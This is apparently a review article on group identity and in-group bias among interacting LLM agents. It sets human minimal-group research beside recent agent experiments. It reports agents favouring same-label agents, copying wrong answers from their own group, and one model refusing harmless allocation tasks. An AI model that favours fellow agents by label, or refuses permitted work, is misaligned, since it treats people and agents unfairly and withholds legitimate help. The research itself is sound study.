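# Group identity and in-group bias among interacting AI agents

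## Human groups built on arbitrary labels

In-group bias is the tendency to treat members of one's own group (the in-group) better than outsiders. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than half a century, and researchers now look for it among AI agents because agents increasingly interact with one another. Agents sometimes favor their own group, repeat its errors, split into factions, settle on shared habits or write about themselves as a collective. Human groups behave in similar ways, but the similarity doesn't show why agents do. An agent might acquire something that could fairly be called a group identity. It might also just react to a label in its instructions, copy other agents or pursue a goal it shares with them, or a human in the background might be steering it.

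An agent here means a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory of past events and the ability to act or send messages. Agents that interact with one another form a population, whether they are copies of one model or several different models. The model alone keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program stores text and adds it to the next prompt. This text serves as the agent's memory and contains standing instructions, a log of events and perhaps notes that the agent wrote earlier. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave each agent a log of who had given how many points to whom and which team everyone belonged to. The log held about thirty events after ten rounds of play. Chen then put each test question in a separate call so that no agent could recall its previous answer. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned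 language model agents*, supplied more: a group label, a short personality description, a trust score for every other agent, and a running summary of events that the program updated every 20 turns.

Agents are convenient subjects because an experimenter can delete either the label or the log while keeping the other, then ask the same question again. Whatever the model absorbed in training remains. Experimenters can't erase a person's history this way, so psychologists who wanted to know what a label does without a history had to create groups that had none.

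### The Bristol experiments

The leading account of group hostility in the 1960s was realistic conflict theory, which traces it to competition over scarce goods. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, planned to create groups without any of the features that might explain discrimination, then add those features back until discrimination appeared. He never reached the second step because, as he reported in his 1970 Scientific American article *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, dividing people into groups was apparently enough to produce discrimination.

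His first subjects were 64 boys aged fourteen and fifteen from one school who already knew each other somewhat, according to *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*, an online account of the study by Age of the Sage. The boys guessed how many dots they had seen on a screen, and the experimenters then told each boy privately that he was, for example, an overestimator. In a second experiment, 48 boys looked at paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and were told they belonged to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group". In both experiments, the experimenters had actually sorted the boys at random.

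Each boy then went through a booklet and divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never give money to himself, which makes this a costless task. In a stake task, the decider can keep some of the money, so generosity costs him something. The boys did not meet as groups, had no existing quarrel, and did not know who else was in their own group. Psychologists call such a group, defined only by an arbitrary label, a minimal group.

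The booklet's pages carried payoff matrices: two rows of numbers, one row per recipient, from which the boy had to choose a single column. Lemyre and Smith (1985), in *Intergroup Discrimination and Self-Esteem in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, print a typical one with thirteen columns. Five of them are enough to show how it works, for a chooser who belongs to the same group as the upper recipient:

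| Matrix as printed | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group member gets | 19 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Out-group member gets | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Joint gain | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 |
| In-group lead | +18 | +9 | 0 | −9 | −18 |

A fair chooser takes 13 and 13. Someone who wants to extract as much money as possible from the experimenter, whoever gets it, takes 7 and 25. The column with 19 and 1 is ambiguous, because it holds both the greatest gain for the in-group and the greatest difference between the groups. A boy who picks it may want his side to have a lot, or he may want it to have more than the other side. Reversing the upper row pulls these two motives apart:

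| Upper row reversed | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group member gets | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Out-group member gets | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Joint gain | 8 | 11 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| In-group lead | +6 | +5 | +3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

The rightmost choice now gives both the largest in-group gain and the largest joint gain, with 19 points for the in-group and 25 for the out-group. A boy who wants the largest difference in his group's favor has to choose the leftmost option, which gives his group 7 points instead of 19.

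When both recipients came from the same group, the boys divided the money roughly evenly. When the recipients came from different groups, many boys favored their own group, even if its member received less as a result. In an example from the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, a boy might award 8 points to the in-group member and 3 to the outsider, although he could have given each of them 13. The in-group member ends up five points ahead of the outsider but gets five fewer than he could have. Tajfel, Billig and Bundy, who published the full results with Claude Flament in 1971, found that joint gain had no significant influence on the choices and in-group gain had some. The clearest influence was the attempt to make the difference between the groups as large as possible, even when this meant giving up other advantages.

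The boys' choices mostly reflected competing motives, and did not cluster in the extreme columns. In their later review of these experiments, *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) call fairness an influential strategy too. Researchers measure the competition between motives with what Ramsey (2025), in *Group bias and discrimination*, lists as "pull" scores. They present the same numbers twice, once with two aims at the same end of the matrix and once with the aims at opposite ends, and calculate how far the choice shifts. The students whom Lemyre and Smith left free to discriminate clearly favored their in-group, but far less than the scale allows. The pull of in-group favoritism against joint gain had a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 4.9, and the maximum for a thirteen-column matrix is 12.

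In 1973, Michael Billig and Tajfel tested whether boys favored their own group simply because they liked people they thought shared their taste for a painter such as Klee. They told subjects that chance had sorted them into groups. Tajfel and Turner report that the favoritism persisted, and that explicitly random groups produced more discrimination than similarity of taste did when nobody mentioned groups.

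### How large the effect is

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled the later experiments on cooperation. People cooperated more with in-group members than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). If the choices follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision toward an in-group partner is more generous than one toward an outsider about 59% of the time. The experiments included natural groups, such as nationalities, as well as laboratory ones, so the figure does not describe minimal groups alone.

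The effect also varied by type of game, which matters for the explanations below. In dictator games, where one person divides the money and the other has no say, it was d = 0.19. It rose to 0.42 where the partners' outcomes depended on each other's choices, as in social dilemmas, in which everyone does best if all contribute but each is tempted to hold back. The paper also concluded that the discrimination came more from favoring the in-group than from punishing the out-group. This is slightly at odds with the behavior of the boys who paid to widen a gap. Part of the explanation may be that a Tajfel matrix links the two recipients' payoffs, so a chooser can hardly help one without affecting the other.

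The most extensive recent study, *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025), found a much larger effect. In a stake task with real money, 1,850 people chose repeatedly between a selfish option and one that cost them a little and gave another player considerably more. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times as high (95% interval 3.44 to 6.11) when the other player was an in-group member, and favoritism appeared in every country. At that ratio, someone who is generous to outsiders one time in five would be generous to fellow members slightly more than half the time. The groups were not quite minimal, however. After sorting people by a color-identification task, the experimenters tried to make the groups matter more by having each person compete against an out-group member for a bonus. That contest probably explains some of the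 gap between this result and the meta-analysis.

In the study, people who were more generous in general discriminated more. Favoritism was also stronger in more individualistic countries, where the researchers had expected it to be weaker.

The strength of the effect also depends on other conditions. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination* (Pechar and Kranton, 2016) reviews four decades of minimal-group studies, and *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) identifies two influences from that review as consistent. Favoritism grows when experimenters make membership more prominent, for instance by presenting it as chosen or by giving members a common fate. It also grows when they invoke norms of loyalty or competition, and shrinks when they invoke norms of equality. Most of the samples consisted of white, middle-class students in rich countries. In *Large-scale cross-societal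 examination of real- and minimal-group biases*, Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) propose comparing bias toward a minimal group with bias toward a cousin or a compatriot, in a study of more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations.

### Why people do it

A simpler explanation is compliance, meaning that subjects favor their own group because they think the experimenter expects it. Sorting people into groups and then asking them to hand out money, knowing only the recipients' groups, strongly suggests that they should choose by group. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology's famous studies, makes this objection to Tajfel's design. Tajfel removed merit, need, reciprocity and prior contact, which people ordinarily consider when they divide something, and used matrices that highlight the contrast between groups. If compliance fully explains the favoritism, the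 effect should vary with the wording of the task and shrink when subjects have a better reason to choose one way or another, such as having their own money at stake.

Tajfel and Turner had two replies to this objection. Interviews after the sessions showed that subjects shared no idea of the "appropriate" way to behave, and the very few who guessed the hypothesis did not always act on it. They also argued that even if a hint does set off the behavior, this doesn't explain why a hint of "groups" so readily produces competition rather than an even split or a joint effort to get as much money as possible from the experimenter. The second reply is good, but it concedes something by moving the cause from the laboratory to the culture. Tajfel's own first explanation was also cultural. He and his colleagues proposed in 1971 that some societies have a "generic" norm for how to treat outsiders. The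 objection is stronger for language models than for schoolboys, because developers train these models to work out what the writer of a prompt wants and to supply it.

Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory to replace the norm account. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the categories they see themselves as belonging to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want their groups to compare well with others. Money is the only basis for comparison in a minimal-group experiment, and a boy who chooses 8 for his group and 3 for the other over 13 for each makes his group compare well. The theory therefore predicts the preference for difference over gain. It also predicts more bias against an out-group that invites comparison, which Turner and Rupert Brown found with children in 1976. The theory applies only if people have accepted the membership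 as part of how they see themselves, not merely if others apply the label.

The theory also predicts that discriminating should raise self-esteem. Lemyre and Smith tested this on 135 Canadian undergraduates, some of whom drew slips assigning them by chance to "Group Red". Among students with a group, those who could discriminate reported higher self-esteem than those who could not. But students who had no group and filled in no matrices also scored relatively high. Lemyre and Smith suggest that being sorted into a group may itself threaten self-esteem and that favoritism restores it. This supports the theory, but in a weaker form than the idea that discriminating leaves people feeling better than before.

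Turner and others later developed self-categorization theory, which emphasizes attention rather than motive. People can see themselves as individuals or as members of any number of categories, and a category affects behavior only while it is active in the situation. On this account, people can show favoritism without seeking esteem. *Mere Membership* (Dunham, 2018) argues that many and perhaps most in-group biases follow spontaneously from sorting oneself into a group, and that they do so from early childhood. The theory predicts that favoritism appears when the label is visible and disappears when it is not. Lee adopted this prediction for agents, where it is easy to apply because a label is visible to an agent only when it is in the prompt. But an agent that merely reacted to a word would produce the same result, so testing the prediction cannot by itself show whether an agent is self-categorizing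 or just compliant.

Favoritism may also have more to do with beliefs than with loyalties. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) describes an unsettled dispute over whether people prefer the welfare of their own group or only expect the groups to behave differently. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi took the second view. He argued that people expect cooperation from members of their own group, and cooperate in turn because they count on the group to look after those who do. The boys in the Bristol procedure could have had such expectations, since each also received money from the other boys' allocations. If Yamagishi is right, favoritism should be strongest where people's outcomes depend on each other. It should also require common knowledge of group membership, because if my partner does not know that we share a group, I have no special reason to expect anything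 from him. The meta-analysis by Balliet and his colleagues supports both points, but it also found some favoritism without interdependence (d = 0.19), in situations such as dictator games. Expected reciprocity also does not easily explain the choice of 8 and 3, since a boy who counts on his group's generosity gains nothing by leaving the group with less money.

The newest rival explanation does not require groups. Deschrijver and Ramsey's *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* reports seven preregistered experiments with more than 1,400 people in Britain. According to the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), each participant chose between two paintings, estimated a number of dots or took part in a coin toss. They then assigned money to one other person, knowing only that person's choice, estimate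 or toss result, and groups were never mentioned. People gave 43.1% more to someone whose outcome matched their own, and they favored a match even when it came from a coin toss.

If sameness alone can produce this bias, then some of what Tajfel measured may not have been about groups. Probably not all of it was due to sameness, since Billig and Tajfel found more discrimination with random groups than with mere similarity. A defender of self-categorization could also answer that "we both got heads" is already a small category. The compliance objection applies here too, because the matching outcome was the only thing participants knew about the other person. The finding still matters for studies of agents, because two agents tagged "Blue" share a word as well as a group, and an experiment that varies only the tag cannot separate the two effects.

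### What "group identity" can mean

Much of the disagreement about agents comes from using one phrase for several findings. At least four of them need separate evidence.

The least demanding form of in-group bias is behavior that follows a label: an agent gives more points, trust or credence to those who share its label. The matrices measure this behavior in people. It is consistent with every theory above, and also with the view that the agent is just completing a text about two teams in the way such texts usually go.

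Stated identification is what a person or agent reports about belonging to a group. Psychologists measure it in people with questionnaires such as the Collective Self-Esteem Scale, which asks whether one's groups are "an important reflection of who I am". Lumen Learning notes that people who score higher on this scale show more in-group favoritism. Chen asks agents to rate how strongly they identify with each group from 1 to 7, then subtracts the out-group rating from the in-group rating. An agent's answers, however, are more generated text, and a model can write warmly about its team without treating the team any better. Establishing whether stated identification is linked to conduct therefore requires data on both.

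A population can also come to share beliefs or conventions, such as a name for a thing, a ritual phrase or a doctrine. Tajfel and Turner defined a group partly by some consensus among its members about the group's worth and what it means to belong to it. People can agree on other matters without any sense of membership. Drivers in one country, for example, keep to the same side of the road, but hardly any of them feel kinship with each other because of it.

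The most demanding sense is loyalty that involves sacrifice and carries over to new situations. The agent gives up points for its group when it could keep them, and continues to do so for members it has never met, on tasks unlike those where the attachment formed. Turner found a modest version of this in humans. When people divided money between themselves and an anonymous other, they kept relatively less if the other belonged to their minimal group. Chen offers agents comparable choices: one point out of ten to display the group's badge, one to disavow a member in public, three to change sides. Giving up points is stronger evidence of loyalty than saying "we", but it could be imitation if the agent has just watched every other member do the same.

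## What a group label alone does to an agent's choices

Each trial uses one short prompt. For example, a trial might assign an agent called A3 to the Blue team and give it ten points to divide between A7, also on the Blue team, and A2, on the Gold team. The prompt includes no other information about the recipients, such as a record of past rounds or a reason why one might deserve more. A3 replies with the number of points for each. Its favoritism is A7's points minus A2's, on a scale from −10 to +10, so giving A7 eight points and A2 two is a favoritism of 6.

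Some of that lead might have nothing to do with teams, since a model could favor the recipient that comes first in the prompt. Chen therefore ran the same trial with the team names hidden and subtracted that result from the first to get the label effect. The names came in arbitrary pairs, such as Blue and Gold or Circle and Square, and Chen reshuffled them for every population so that no name carried a meaning. The decider had played ten rounds with both recipients, but Chen withheld the log of those rounds, so the agent could not know that they had met.

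Earlier research looked for group bias in what models write. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are", then examined the tone of the completions. Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, favored "us" and disparaged "them". So did some models trained further to follow instructions. People who chat with such models show a similar bias. Their sentences about an in-group were 86% more likely to be positive, and those about an out-group 158% more likely to be negative, according to Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*. Models tuned on human feedback were less hostile to out-groups, while training on partisan text made models roughly five times more hostile. The prompts did not place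 the model in any group or ask it to decide anything, so the results concern the tone of text about groups.

### Points the agent cannot keep

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) recreated the Bristol experiment with 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent played a boarding-school pupil whose profile gave a name, an age and some interests. The researchers split the agents at random into two equal groups. On each trial, an agent chose one column from a thirteen-column matrix of payoffs for two other pupils. The two were both from its own group, both from the other group, or one from each. The same-group pairs provide a baseline because the labels give no reason to prefer either pupil.

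The three kinds of matrix differ in how much the outsider loses for each point the in-group member gains. In the table, the in-group member's payoff comes first, and the same-group averages start with pairs from the agent's own group.

| Outsider's loss per point gained | Payoffs at column 7 (even) | Average column, same-group pairs | Average column, mixed pairs | Payoffs at the column nearest the mixed average |
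|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 6.8 and 6.7 | 4.7 | 4 and −5 |
| 1 | 12 and 12 | 6.8 and 6.9 | 4.2 | 15 and 9 |
| ½ | −2 and −2 | 6.8 and 6.5 | 2.8 | 11 and −10 |

When both pupils were in the same group, the agents chose columns near the middle on average. When the pupils were in different groups, the agents shifted toward the in-group member in all three matrices, and most where this hurt the outsider least. They favored the in-group member in the first matrix even though this lowers the pupils' joint total, from 0 at column 7 to −9 at column 1. The third matrix is weaker evidence because the column that treats the pupils equally leaves both with a loss, while the columns at either end give the largest joint total, 5 points. An agent that only wanted to hand out as many points as possible could pick either end and use the label only to choose between them.

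These matrices also can't separate the two motives that Tajfel distinguished, giving the in-group member more and widening the gap with the out-group member, because moving to a lower column does both. When Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of the second matrix, the choices moved toward the other end, so the agents were responding to the payoffs and not just favoring low column numbers.

The explanations from Student 32, an agent in Group A, follow the same pattern. It picked the even column for both kinds of same-group pair and called it fair. With a mixed pair, it picked the first column of the third matrix, which gave 19 points to its own side and −14 to the other, and wrote "I want to support my own group member the most". An agent attached to its group would write this, and so would a model playing a schoolchild in a story about two groups.

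Factors other than the label may also have influenced the agents' choices in this experiment. After each trial the agents saved a written reflection to memory, and their bias grew from the early trials to the late ones. Their prompt also included the line "Your own final outcome depends on how others allocate points to you", which may have led them to expect mutual favors, as Yamagishi proposed people do. Chen removed both influences and found a label effect of only 2.7 points out of ten on the same model, one of the smaller effects in that study. The tasks differ too much for the gap between the two results to measure what memory and role-play contribute, but the gap is a reason not to attribute all of the pupils' bias to their labels.

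According to Chen, Lee sorted agents into arbitrary groups in *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), had them make one allocation at no loss to themselves, and found that they favored the in-group. Because there was only one decision, no history could build up. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues also cite Lee's paper as reproducing the minimal-group effect.

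### What happens when giving has a cost

Chen's no-stake prompt included the sentence "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." The stake prompt was the same except that the agent could keep some or all of the ten points. Chen ran both versions on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, with eight populations of agents for each model and task. The table gives the label effect for ten of the eighteen models, in points out of ten.

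| Model | Costless task | Stake task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when the agents could not keep points for themselves. Among these, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could. On GPT-4.1 mini, the effect per ten points was the same with 4 coins to divide as with 100. In a different setting, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for other models when it had to give up less to help them.

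To find out why the prompt with no option to keep points produced such large effects, Chen changed it one phrase at a time, with 72 calls for each version. Under the original wording, 54–58% of replies gave all ten points to one recipient. Deleting "you receive nothing either way" cut this to 25%, even though the payoff rules stayed the same. The phrase may have hinted that the choice was a gesture requiring no sacrifice. When Chen added an option to keep points, no reply gave all ten points to one recipient, and the label effect fell to about 2.6.

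Rewriting the whole prompt also had large effects. The costless label effect varied by 3 to 5 points across four wordings, including one in plain prose and one that used "team" instead of "group". The word "team" alone pushed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra to the maximum of 10. In the stake task, the label effect stayed small on every model and under every wording, with a median range of 1.2 points.

Chen concludes that a model acts out its group membership when it gives up none of its own points in the split, and mostly stops when it has to give some up. The wording tests support this, but the fall from 6 points to 2 overstates the change, partly because agents that keep points have fewer to give. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. An agent that keeps 8.7 has only 1.3 left to give, so its favoritism cannot exceed 1.3. An agent that keeps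 any points also can't make a ten-to-nothing split.

In the wording test, agents kept about four points, and Chen describes the rest as divided almost evenly. But if the agents were even-handed when the labels were hidden, a lead of 2.6 on the remaining six points means roughly 4.3 for the in-group member and 1.7 for the outsider, so about 72% of what they gave away went to their own side. The same calculation gives about 81% for the lead of 6.2 on GPT-4.1 mini, when agents could not keep any points. The label therefore shifts far fewer points when the agent can keep some, but it may affect the choice between the two recipients nearly as much.

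### Models that split evenly or refuse

With nothing at stake, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points evenly whatever the labels, so there was no label effect for a stake to reduce. Not every language model, then, shows favoritism when it reads about two groups. The differences between models are also hard to explain as a simple effect of capability. Chen cites a 2024 study by Yan Leng and Yuan Yuan in which such effects grew with model capacity, and the effect in OpenAI's models does rise from 1.6 points on the smallest model to 9.6 on GPT-5.6 Terra. But it drops to zero on Astra, a more advanced model.

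An even split can reflect indifference to the groups or a trained habit of fairness that would not hold under other conditions. Astra and Sonnet 5.5 take sides after reading a history in which others did, which suggests that splitting evenly is a default that other evidence can override.

Some models decline the task altogether. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave a minimal-group allocation task to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The prompt either named the psychological study or presented the task as routine, and the groups were either the familiar Klee and Kandinsky ones or nonsense names assigned by coin toss. Bose's software at first counted many of the model's refusals as unreadable replies, because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones.

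With the Klee and Kandinsky groups, the model refused 14.4% of the time when the task seemed routine and 23.8% when the prompt named the study. With the nonsense groups, naming the study lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%, perhaps because it made clear that no real person would lose out. Adding one sentence that described the agent as agreeable or disagreeable brought refusals below 5% in every version.

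When the prompt named the study and the model answered, with either no personality or an agreeable one, it gave the in-group member more, by 21–25% of the pot with the painters' groups and 13–15% with the nonsense groups. Bose treats these figures with caution because the model refused at a different rate in each condition. The remaining answers understate the bias if the model refuses mainly when it would otherwise have discriminated, and overstate it if the model refuses mainly when it would have split evenly.

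Telling a model which study it is in can also bring out the behavior the study is famous for. The same model never adopted an obviously wrong majority answer in a line-judgment task that looked routine, but it did so 83% of the time when Bose told it the task was a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Minimal-group experiments are about as well known, so a model that recognizes one may favor its own group because that is the textbook result.

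### The comparison with people

Tajfel's boys could not pay themselves either, so their choices should be compared with the agents' results when favoring a group cost them nothing. The stake task can't show that agents differ from the boys, because nobody knows what the boys would have done if they could have kept the money. They might also have kept much of it, leaving less with which to favor their own group. A proper comparison would put the same people through both tasks, as Chen did with models.

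Experiments in which people have something at stake, such as Turner's and the 20-country study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, find favoritism. Established groups, such as political parties, can have the same effect. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) describes a 2007 study by Fowler and Kam in which people dividing money gave more to supporters of their own party, even at personal cost. Like these people, most of the agents continued to favor those who shared their label when they could keep points for themselves.

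Agents and people differ more in the costless task, where the agents look more extreme. Bose takes an in-group lead of about 35% of the pot, or 3.5 points out of ten, as the human benchmark. The agents' median lead is about 6 points in the costless task, well above the benchmark, and about 2 points in the stake task, below it. The benchmark is only a rough guide because it summarizes many different experiments in one number. Still, a researcher who used the costless task to simulate people would probably get groups that are too partisan from some models and groups with no bias at all from others.

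"Cost" also means something different in the two cases. Tajfel's boys divided money that somebody would take home, while an agent's points are only numbers in a prompt, and it can't spend them in these one-shot trials. The stake task shows how a model responds to a description of a sacrifice, which is useful to anyone who builds simulated societies out of such descriptions. It doesn't show whether the model would behave the same way with something it needed, such as computing time for its own task.

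Another human experiment is relevant to the line about the agent's "own final outcome" in Wang and colleagues' prompt. In 1996, Gagnon and Bourhis sorted 94 undergraduates into groups by coin toss and made some students' outcomes independent of other participants' decisions. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that these students discriminated as much as those who depended on the others, so people apparently didn't need the hope of a returned favor to discriminate. The experiment with the pupils always included that line, so it can't show whether its agents needed that hope.

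### From favoritism to identity

Chen's results fit the idea that agents favor their group only because the task seems to call for it, since the label effect varied with the wording and shrank once the decider could keep points. An agent with a real attachment to the Blue team would have little reason to drop its most lopsided choices just because a remark about its own payoff was deleted. Still, an experiment's wording affects people too, and a person who cares about a group may also care about money.

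The two-point difference that remains when something is at stake is no better as evidence of identity. The team names are still the only information that distinguishes the recipients, so any consistent difference in how the agent treats them has to follow the names. The agent's own team name also matches one recipient's, and neither Chen nor Wang and colleagues tested whether a matching tag that doesn't mark a group would have the same effect.

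An agent can also favor its team in the stake task without sacrificing anything. Suppose it keeps four points whoever the recipients are, then gives four to its teammate A7 and two to A2. It has favored its team over A2 but given up none of its own points. An agent that sacrifices for its team should keep fewer points when a recipient shares its label, as Turner's subjects did. The label effect cannot measure this, because every decision in Chen's test offered one recipient from each side.

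A group label affects more than how agents allocate points. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found that a one-sentence assignment to "Group Blue" made models more likely to copy wrong answers from Blue agents and less likely to copy them from Green ones, though the effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering. However, a habit of treating matching labels as relevant would produce the same result, even if the models didn't see themselves as Blue.

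How strongly agents say they identify with their group would be more direct evidence, if it correlated with their choices. In Gagnon and Bourhis's experiment, students who identified more strongly with their coin-toss group favored it more, as social identity theory predicts. But the researchers asked about identification after the allocations, so some students may have inferred their attachment from what they had just done. Chen asked agents similar questions, but only after ten rounds of play, so the label-only trials have no identification scores to compare with the points.

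## How shared history produces favoritism

Agents that meet repeatedly can judge one another by past conduct as well as by group label. A record of that conduct might increase favoritism because an agent becomes attached to its group, repays members who were generous to it, or continues whatever pattern it finds in the record. All three lead the agent to favor its in-group, so an experimenter who only lets agents play and then measures favoritism can't distinguish between them.

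### How small differences add up

Lee simulated 500 turns of social life among twenty agents, ten in a group called Kappa and ten in a group called Tilon. On each turn the program paired one agent with a target at random, and the agent chose one of six ways to treat the target. Every agent started with a trust score of 0.5 for every other agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then changed the scores by fixed rules.

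| Action | Actor's trust in the target | Target's trust in the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Compliment | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Offer an alliance | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Stay neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Gossip about a third agent | −0.05 | 0 |
| Criticize | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Gossip also lowers the listener's trust in its subject by 0.05, and a target accepts an alliance only if its trust is above 0.55. Lee then calculated a bias for each agent:

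*in-group bias = average trust in members of its own group − average trust in members of the other group*

If agents compliment members of their own group on 60% of turns and outsiders on 50%, and otherwise stay neutral, they come to trust their own group slightly more. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair meets about 2.63 times in 500 turns. Each compliment raises trust by 0.15 in both directions, so trust rises by 2.63 × 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.237 within a group and by 2.63 × 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.197 between groups. From a starting value of 0.5, average trust reaches 0.737 within groups and 0.697 between them, a bias of 0.04. Nobody could detect the ten-point difference in compliment rates by watching one pair, because two agents meet only two or three times.

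Lee's calibration, a simulation without a language model, gives a bias of 0.119 for the same difference, three times what the published rules imply. The published rules fit the results better. Agents running on Llama 3.1 complimented their own group 11.9 percentage points more often than the other group and ended with a bias of 0.033. For that gap, the rules predict a bias of 0.047, or slightly less because trust can't rise above 1, while the calibration predicts about 0.14.

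The experiment covered six fairly small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with twenty runs per condition. When the prompts hid the target's group, the average bias stayed within 0.008 of zero on every model. When the prompts showed the group, the bias ranged from +0.014 on OLMo 2 to +0.100 on Qwen3, and it was still growing at turn 500. The agents discriminated mainly by being neutral toward outsiders more often, instead of kind. No model criticized or gossiped more when group labels were visible. Balliet and his colleagues found a similar pattern in people.

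In the worked example, the differences only add up. In the actual simulation, they could also compound, because the program included an agent's trust scores in each of its prompts. An agent that ignored labels but was kinder to those it trusted would keep widening a gap that labels had created. The scores alone didn't create the gap, since agents that couldn't see the labels also had scores in their prompts and showed no bias. Still, the final figures combine the agents' response to the labels with their response to the scores.

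Two results suggest that the label still had some influence of its own. One Qwen3 agent from Kappa trusted a Tilon agent and a Kappa agent equally, at exactly 0.50, but on consecutive turns it greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the Kappa agent. When Lee removed the labels from the list of trust scores, which cut them from as many as 21 mentions per prompt to two, the models kept between 34% and 80% of their bias.

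Lee also tested whether the agents showed favoritism only because the prompt seemed to call for it. In separate runs, Lee used a prompt stating that the groups competed and that cohesion could bring an advantage. The standardized effect was smaller under this prompt on four of the six models, which Lee takes as evidence against that explanation. But three of those four gave compliments on 98–99% of turns in these runs, so their compliment rates could hardly differ between groups.

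### Ten rounds of play, then one decision

Chen separated the effect of team labels from the effect of shared history by testing agents after play had ended. Eight agents in two teams played ten rounds, and in each round every agent divided ten points between a teammate and an outsider. Afterward, an agent such as A3 divided points between its teammate A7 and the outsider A2 twice, once with the log of those rounds in its prompt and once without. The team labels were visible both times. The history effect is A3's favoritism with the log minus its favoritism without it.

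When agents could keep points for themselves, a log of shared history increased the in-group's lead on 13 of 15 OpenAI models, and on 11 of them the increase was between about 3.5 and 8 points out of ten. On GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, the group label alone produced a lead of 1.8 points, and the log added 3.8. On the more capable GPT-5.6 Terra, the label produced a lead of 2.3 points, and the log added 7.8, which brought the lead to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. When agents could not keep points, the log added only 0.4 points on both GPT-4.1 mini and Terra. Chen attributes this to a ceiling, since agents given only the label already gave most of the points to the in-group.

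Part of the history effect comes from agents giving away more points after reading the log. Those that had read it kept at most 2.8 of their ten points, except on Astra and GPT-4.1 nano. If an agent keeps six points and gives three to its teammate and one to the outsider, the teammate's lead is two points. If the agent reads the log, keeps nothing and gives them 7.5 and 2.5, the lead grows to five, although the teammate still gets 75% of the points given away.

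Favoritism grew with the length of the shared record. Chen varied the number of rounds from 0 to 20 and found that Terra's favoritism came close to its maximum after two rounds, while that of GPT-4.1 and o3 was still rising between ten and twenty. The speed of Terra's change doesn't settle whether it reflects attachment. Two rounds leave only about six entries in the record, which is little time for an attachment to form, but the boys in Tajfel's experiments favored their groups after no contact at all.

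The log also affected how agents treated strangers. Chen added one line to it about two newcomers, one on each team, who had not interacted with anyone. On 13 of the 15 models, agents favored the newcomer with their own label more if they had read the log. On GPT-4.1 mini the difference was 3.5 points, nearly as large as the effect toward agents it had played with.

These sizes depend on how Chen worded the task. Putting it in plain prose cut the history effect from 3.8 points to −0.1 on GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.5 to 0.6 on GPT-4o. Nine stronger models kept an effect above 2 points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong claim only for those. But several of the stronger models give every point to the in-group once they have read the log, so their scores couldn't rise even if some further change strengthened the favoritism. The models whose scores could still rise include those that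 lost the effect when the wording changed.

### Known names and fresh aliases

Favoritism often survived when Chen removed the team labels from the question but left the log in place. A3 can still look up A7's team and past behavior in the log, so this result doesn't show that the preference lasts without a label.

To rule out name recognition, Chen gave the two candidates new names that didn't appear in the log. With the labels hidden, the new names reduced favoritism to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.6 points to 0.1 on Claude Haiku 4.5. With the labels visible, the new names made no difference on 11 of the OpenAI models and changed the result by at most 1.4 points on the other four.

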